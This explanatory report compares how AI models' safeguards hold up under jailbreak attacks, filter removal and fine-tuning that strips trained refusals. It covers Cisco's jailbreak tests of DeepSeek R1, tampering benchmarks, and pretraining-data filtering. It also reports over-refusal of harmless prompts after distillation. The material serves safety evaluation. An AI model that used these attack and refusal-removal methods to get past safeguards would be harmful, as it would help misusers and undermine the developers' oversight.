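Results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much the rate depends on what testers ask. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, found in November 2026 that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, which took place on simulated networks called cyber ranges, built for such exercises. A model could reasonably treat breaking into a simulated network as legitimate work, so the absence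 of refusals there doesn't contradict Arena's 8.4%. It does mean that the model's trained refusals can't be expected to prevent all hacking.

### Gray Swan's tracker and repeated attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contained 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models, and it uses the attacks they find in later tests.

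Two of the benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt to get a model's help with chemical or biological weapons gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, attempts to break 24 models succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

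A break means every safeguard in the tested system failed, so the break rate doesn't show how much each one contributed. People can use GPT-6.1 Terra only as a service, and its 0.3% break rate applies to that service. Nemotron's 11.4% rate would apply to a downloaded copy only if Gray Swan ran the model without a filter.

Rates for a single attempt also look lower than the risk from someone who keeps trying. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then

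chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| System and test | One attempt | Ten attempts, if independent | Fifty attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical test | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical test | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November contest | 11.4% | 70% | 99.8% |

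Repeated attempts at the same request aren't really independent. In Arena's tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of single runs, so the formula predicts at least one success in five attempts for 95% of requests, but the measured figure was 68.3%. Some requests succeed almost every time and others almost never, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. It still helped, and the average across all 15 models rose from about 15% for single runs to 28.8% for at least one success in five.

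The calculation also leaves out a company's ability to stop repeated attempts. A company that runs a closed model can ban someone who asks for help with a chemical weapon fifty times, while a person running a downloaded copy can keep asking indefinitely.

Many safety grades do not account for repetition. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry group MLCommons, warns that its test uses single artificial prompts rather than sustained conversations. Its grades are also relative. A good grade means a system appears no riskier than a reference group of available models, so if the whole group got worse, a model could keep its grade while becoming less safe.

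### Tests by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In 2025, it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and concluded that DeepSeek's lagged on all four. It also named censorship as a risk to companies and consumers. In its next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI reported capability first and placed the model about eight months behind the frontier.

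CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship. It found the model highly censored in Chinese, at about the same rate as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. As with other comparisons across languages, this pattern alone doesn't show whether training or a filter was responsible.

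CAISI's latest test of a Kimi model was its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July 2026. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive hacking. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies ran only some of the usual evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards. The agencies therefore probably tested the model through a hosted service, which may have had a filter.

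If the agencies had found that Kimi K3 refused, a possible filter would be a serious problem, because they couldn't have told whether the weights or the service caused the refusal. It matters much less for compliance, because a filter can stop a harmful answer but can't make a model write one. If Kimi K3 attempted the work through a filtered service, neither its training nor the filter prevented it, and a downloaded copy would probably attempt it too. The main exceptions would be if the host had altered the weights or a system prompt had encouraged the model to comply.

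In its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking by prompt injection better than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

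For the joint test of hacking ability, the agencies tested the American closed models without the system-level safeguards that are active in the public versions. TechInformed reports a success rate on the exploit test of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Turning the safeguards off makes sense when measuring capability, since a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the closed models. The Artificial Analysis index is a better measure of that because it leaves closed models' filters on.

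### Cisco's fifty prompts

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published one of the first outside safety tests of the model. They sent it 50 jailbreak prompts based on HarmBench. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that R1 gave harmful answers to all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26%.

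DeepSeek later reported much higher HarmBench safety scores for R1 than Cisco's result, which amounts to 0%. DeepSeek's scores range from 35% to 96%, depending on the filter and on whether the judge counts the reasoning.

Chance can't explain the difference. Even at DeepSeek's lowest score, R1 would give an unsafe response to 65% of requests. If Cisco had drawn 50 requests at random and tested them in the same way, the probability that all 50 would fail is

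0.65^50 ≈ 0.0000000004

or less than one in two billion. The two tests must have differed in some important way.

The filter can explain only part of the gap, because R1 scored at least 35% in DeepSeek's test even without it. Dyos names no endpoint for Cisco's test, but the endpoint hardly matters for judging what R1's weights allow, because any filter that was there stopped nothing.

The attack is a better explanation. "HarmBench" can refer to quite different tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a version that sends each of 400 harmful requests directly, while the original test wraps them in 16 methods of attack. If DeepSeek sent the requests directly and Cisco added a jailbreak to each, Cisco's test was far harder. In DeepSeek's own experiments, adversarial templates raised R1's unsafe rate on other questions from about 25% to 86%. At that rate, R1 would fail on all 50 prompts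 about once in 2,000 tests, compared with about once in 13 at a rate of 95%. Cisco's attack would therefore need to have been somewhat stronger than DeepSeek's templates, or its judge stricter, and either is plausible.

The mix of requests makes the gap between Cisco's and DeepSeek's results slightly harder to explain. DeepSeek blames R1's low score partly on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. Dyos, describing what R1 gave Cisco, mentions misinformation, chemical recipes and instructions for cybercrime, but no lyrics. If Cisco's sample left out requests for copyrighted material, R1 should have done better on it than on DeepSeek's full set.

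| Possible difference | What it could explain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The gap between DeepSeek's scores with and without it | Why an unfiltered score would be 0% rather than 35% or more |
| Attack added to the request | Probably most of the remaining gap | How R1 would score on Cisco's 50 requests without the attack |
| Harmful reasoning counted | 23 points in DeepSeek's unfiltered test | How many of Cisco's 50 failures were in the final answer |
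| Judge | Possibly a few points, possibly many | How DeepSeek's judge would label Cisco's answers |
| Choice of requests | Little, and perhaps in the wrong direction | How DeepSeek's scores vary across the same kinds of harm |

To settle this, someone would have to run the same 50 requests on the same copy of R1, with and without the attack, and have both judges evaluate all the answers.

Cisco's figure is also imprecise. R1 failed all 50 tests, which is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 93%, and o1-preview failed 13 of 50, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 16% to 40%. The gap is still much too large to be due to chance, but outsiders could use o1-preview only as a service, so some of its refusals may have come from a filter. The result is therefore strong evidence that R1's weights provided little protection against that kind of attack, but weaker evidence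 that OpenAI trained its model better. It also doesn't measure how often R1 would comply with harmful requests made without an attack.

### Is it fair to compare a filtered model with a bare one?

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst. Many such comparisons test closed services with their filters in place but open-weight models without filters, so developers of open-weight models could fairly object that the comparison is unequal.

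The argument for this comparison is that it assesses each model in the form people can obtain. Someone planning a fraud can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it without filters, but can't run GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's filters. Giving the open-weight model credit for a filter would mean assuming that the fraudster will install it. On this view, the comparison if anything makes open-weight models look safer than they are, because a misuser can also change the weights.

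The argument against testing a model without filters is that most people aren't trying to misuse it. Many use an open-weight model through a company that filters requests, as Microsoft does by default, and their experience may be closer to that of a closed service. Artificial Analysis says its index should help users and decision-makers choose suitable models. A bank choosing a model for customer service needs to know how it performs behind the filter the bank would install, and a score for the bare model could lead the bank to reject a suitable system.

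Misusers who can't afford the hardware to run the bare model have to go through a host. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center suggests extending safety obligations to companies that host models. If all hosts had to filter, tests of the bare model would overstate what a casual misuser could get. For now, such a person can look for a host that filters little.

Closed services also vary so much in how well they resist misuse that having filters does not make a service safe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four closed models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test's attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave reliable help for under $300, which is a small obstacle for a serious attacker. An open-weight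 model could be easier to misuse than the first two models and still be about as hard to misuse as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The comparison between closed and open-weight models is therefore fair for judging what a determined misuser can obtain, but it can't rank the quality of developers' training. A developer could raise a closed model's score by adding a filter, without changing the weights. Publishing an excellent guard model doesn't raise an open-weight model's score, so its developer has to improve the training itself. That may be a useful incentive, since the effects of training remain in the downloaded weights, but it means that equal scores can reflect different kinds of work.

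Some testers try to remove the filter's effect from the score. The cloud company Ubicloud leaves out prompts that a provider blocked before they reached the model, and reports them separately. This avoids crediting the model for prompts the filter blocked, but the result still isn't the model's refusal rate without the filter. Suppose a provider blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 45 of the other 60. Ubicloud's method gives a refusal rate of 75%. Without the filter, the rate would be 83% if the model refused 38 of the 40 blocked prompts, and 55% if it refused only 10 of them.

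For an open-weight model, a tester can run the same weights with and without the maker's filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with its filter active, and on another company's service with no filter added. The model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so either the reasoning or the filter could explain a difference in refusals. A third run, on the other company's service with reasoning switched on, would help separate the two effects.

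Comparing the safety training of open and closed models requires help from the closed models' developers. They could give outside testers a version with its trained refusals but no filter, much as the American developers did for the government's hacking tests. To find out how much the safety training contributes, testers would also need a version without it. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside evaluators unlimited API queries to a model with no filters and no safety training. Evaluators with that access could measure the effect of Z.ai's safety training by running the same requests on that model and the released GLM weights, provided the two versions differed in nothing else.

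## How well trained safety survives changes to the weights

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filter, but every download includes the trained behaviour. This is a common argument for training safety into a model instead of relying on filters. The argument also assumes that nobody changes the weights afterwards, which is often false because anyone who has the weights can train them further.

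Removing trained safety takes more work than leaving out a filter, which takes none, but the difference can be small. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Researchers often measure how hard it is to undo safety training by counting training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Developers of specialised defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*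 adds that some changes to the weights need no retraining, so a step count can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five Llama variants with built-in defences. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of the original's score on a general knowledge test. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they helped with a harmful request. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the modifications.

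Without the limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so the modified model might agree to any request but be little help. The final scores can also overstate the effect of the modification. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before modification.

The defences mostly failed. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data. In the best result, a tuned defence on Qwen3-8B cut the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a company that accidentally trains on a few harmful documents, even if it can't stop a determined attacker.

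Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text also raised harm scores, though by less than malicious training did. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own customer notices could therefore accidentally make it more willing to write the fraudulent email. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures safety throughout fine-tuning, because testing only before and after can't show when safety was lost.

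### Declining to answer and not knowing the answer

A model can fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge, and a tester could easily confuse the two. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0 because it refused the questions, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. After OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

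An attacker can remove a refusal just by changing how the model responds to requests it already understands. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the attacker has to find accurate material and train the model on it. Missing knowledge should therefore be a more durable safeguard than refusal, but only for tasks that require specialised facts, and writing the bank email doesn't.

### Deep Ignorance

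In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text from pretraining data could make a model durably ignorant of biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used an existing set of research documents and multiple-choice questions as a fairly harmless substitute for the weapons-relevant biology.

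A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

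Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy on the original questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, one of the post-training defences.

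O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension. But the models were weak for their size, and the researchers warn that removing so much training text may have effects that standard tests miss. They did not train the models as assistants, so trained refusals cannot explain the filtered models' low scores on the removed subject.

The protection failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no version withstood further training combined with supplied text. A model that can search the web has the same weakness, although someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model.

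Filtering pretraining data also seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text and didn't get consistently more durable models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

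### Newer work on making ignorance last

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the amount of information in the weights can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, the model is a single number that starts at 0. Each training example moves it a fraction η of the way toward a target. One harmful example has a target of +1 or −1, and all the others have a target of 0. If k harmless examples follow the harmful one, the model ends at

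final value = ±η(1 − η)^k

With η = 0.5, the model ends at ±0.5 if the harmful example comes last and at ±0.0625 if three harmless ones follow it. The sign reveals the harmful target in both cases, so the weights contain the same information. But the second model ends further from the target and has more to relearn, so the knowledge is harder to detect from its behaviour. The researchers also construct a model that contains no information about the target and still learns it in one step.

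The researchers then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. They rewrote the models' weights to change the learning speed while keeping the answers the same, without adding any knowledge, and trained each version for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
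|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering after accounting for how the weights are written. Their results support a narrower claim, that relearning speed in a short attack is a poor measure of what filtering removed. The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions but scored 6 points lower on new ones. With only three runs per version, that gap could reflect chance or knowledge the filtered model still lacked. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

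Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of a training set. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also updated the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers it took to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered model.

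| Parameters | Documents filtered | Individual tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

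At the largest size, suppression multiplied the training needed by 20 and barely affected the prediction of general text. It damaged answers about biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than document filtering did. The advantage grew with model size, which is promising, but the largest model is still tiny by current standards.

The absolute numbers are less impressive, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model. When the researchers continued the attack well past this point, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than one made by token filtering, which hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can waste good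 text.

Document filtering withstood only about 0.1 million tokens of training here but 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer exam questions. A claim that a safeguard withstands some amount of training therefore means little unless readers also know what the attacker was trying to recover.

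### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue against judging an open-weight model by its refusal rate, because that tests only the released version. They consider an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

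Training gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. The researchers also gave versions of the model extra training in biology (with access to a web browser) or hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version of o3 that doesn't refuse for the biology comparison.

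In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. The extra hacking training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. In the simulated networks, every model failed every exercise unless it received hints.

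The study assumes the refusals will be removed, so it doesn't measure how durable they are. It examines what people could then do with the weights, and how much that adds to what they could already do with models available for download. This is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the result depends on the date because each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

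The other open-weight models didn't get the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. The scores for gpt-oss may also be too low, because its malicious training used a fairly small dataset and an attacker might find better tools.

The study also offers a rough check on OpenAI's pretraining filter. The closed model o4-mini is similar to gpt-oss in general ability but had about twice as much biology data in pretraining. With refusals removed from both, they did about equally well in biology. This suggests that the filter had little effect, though the models may differ in other ways. OpenAI only reduced its biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their target subject, which may explain the different results.

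METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it adopted. One recommendation was to show which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of gpt-oss that had lost its refusals but had no extra training in biology or hacking. It told METR that it has set some internal thresholds for "High" capability, but it didn't publish them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but can't check the conclusion that gpt-oss fell below the threshold.

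### Safety lost by accident in the DeepSeek-R1 family

Distillation can also change how a model handles harmful requests. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used risky questions in Chinese to compare the six models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same families. On average, the distilled models refused slightly less often (59.4% against 60.7%) but gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%).

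Most of these comparisons aren't true before-and-after tests. According to DeepSeek's documentation, five of the six distilled models started from versions without instruction tuning, so they never had the safety training of the models they are compared with. Only the largest started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same pair in English.

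| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Safe answers, requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Safe answers, misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Conversations in which the model did not attempt phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusals, risky questions in Chinese | 52.5% | 55.1% |
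| Harmful answers, risky questions in Chinese | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Safety fell on all four English tests and improved in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original Llama was trained on little Chinese text, and that distillation helped it understand the Chinese questions. The phishing test is the closest to the bank email, and it shows almost no loss of safety because the original model already attempted phishing in 96% of conversations.

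Zhou and colleagues think that the fine-tuning inadvertently weakened Llama's existing safety training. They also noticed that Llama usually refuses at once, while the distilled model refuses only if its written reasoning concludes that the request is unsafe. If the reasoning never considers safety, the model answers. Refusing fewer unsafe requests didn't make the model more helpful with harmless ones. Its rate of full refusals on those rose from 2.4% to 4.4%, though this was only five more of the 250 prompts.

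Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair R1 and all six distilled models by fine-tuning them on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and step-by-step reasoning. The average refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. (The paper's text reports a rise of 18.39 points, but its table shows 8.39.) Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while results in mathematics and science were mixed.

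The repair shows that another developer can restore some safety cheaply. But the researchers don't report testing for over-refusal, so some of the extra refusals may be of harmless requests. They also didn't test whether the repair survives more fine-tuning, and the results for other safety fine-tuning give little reason to think it would.

### Which copy a test describes

A test of the bare model covers only the file the developer released, but many users run a copy that someone has compressed, merged with another model or trained further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to consider the whole range of versions others might make.

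This makes it harder to tell who or what caused a refusal. If China Unicom's repaired R1 refuses to write the bank email and DeepSeek's R1 writes it, China Unicom's training caused the refusal. If a modified gpt-oss writes the email, that doesn't show that OpenAI failed to train the original to refuse. A modified copy needs its own row in the four-cell table of training and filters, because neither "safety training" nor "no safety training" describes it accurately.

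A tester can find out what a modification changed by sending the same requests to the released file and the modified copy, with no filter on either. The tester should also measure each model's knowledge, because a modification that damages it could lower the rate of unsafe responses without adding any refusals.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.
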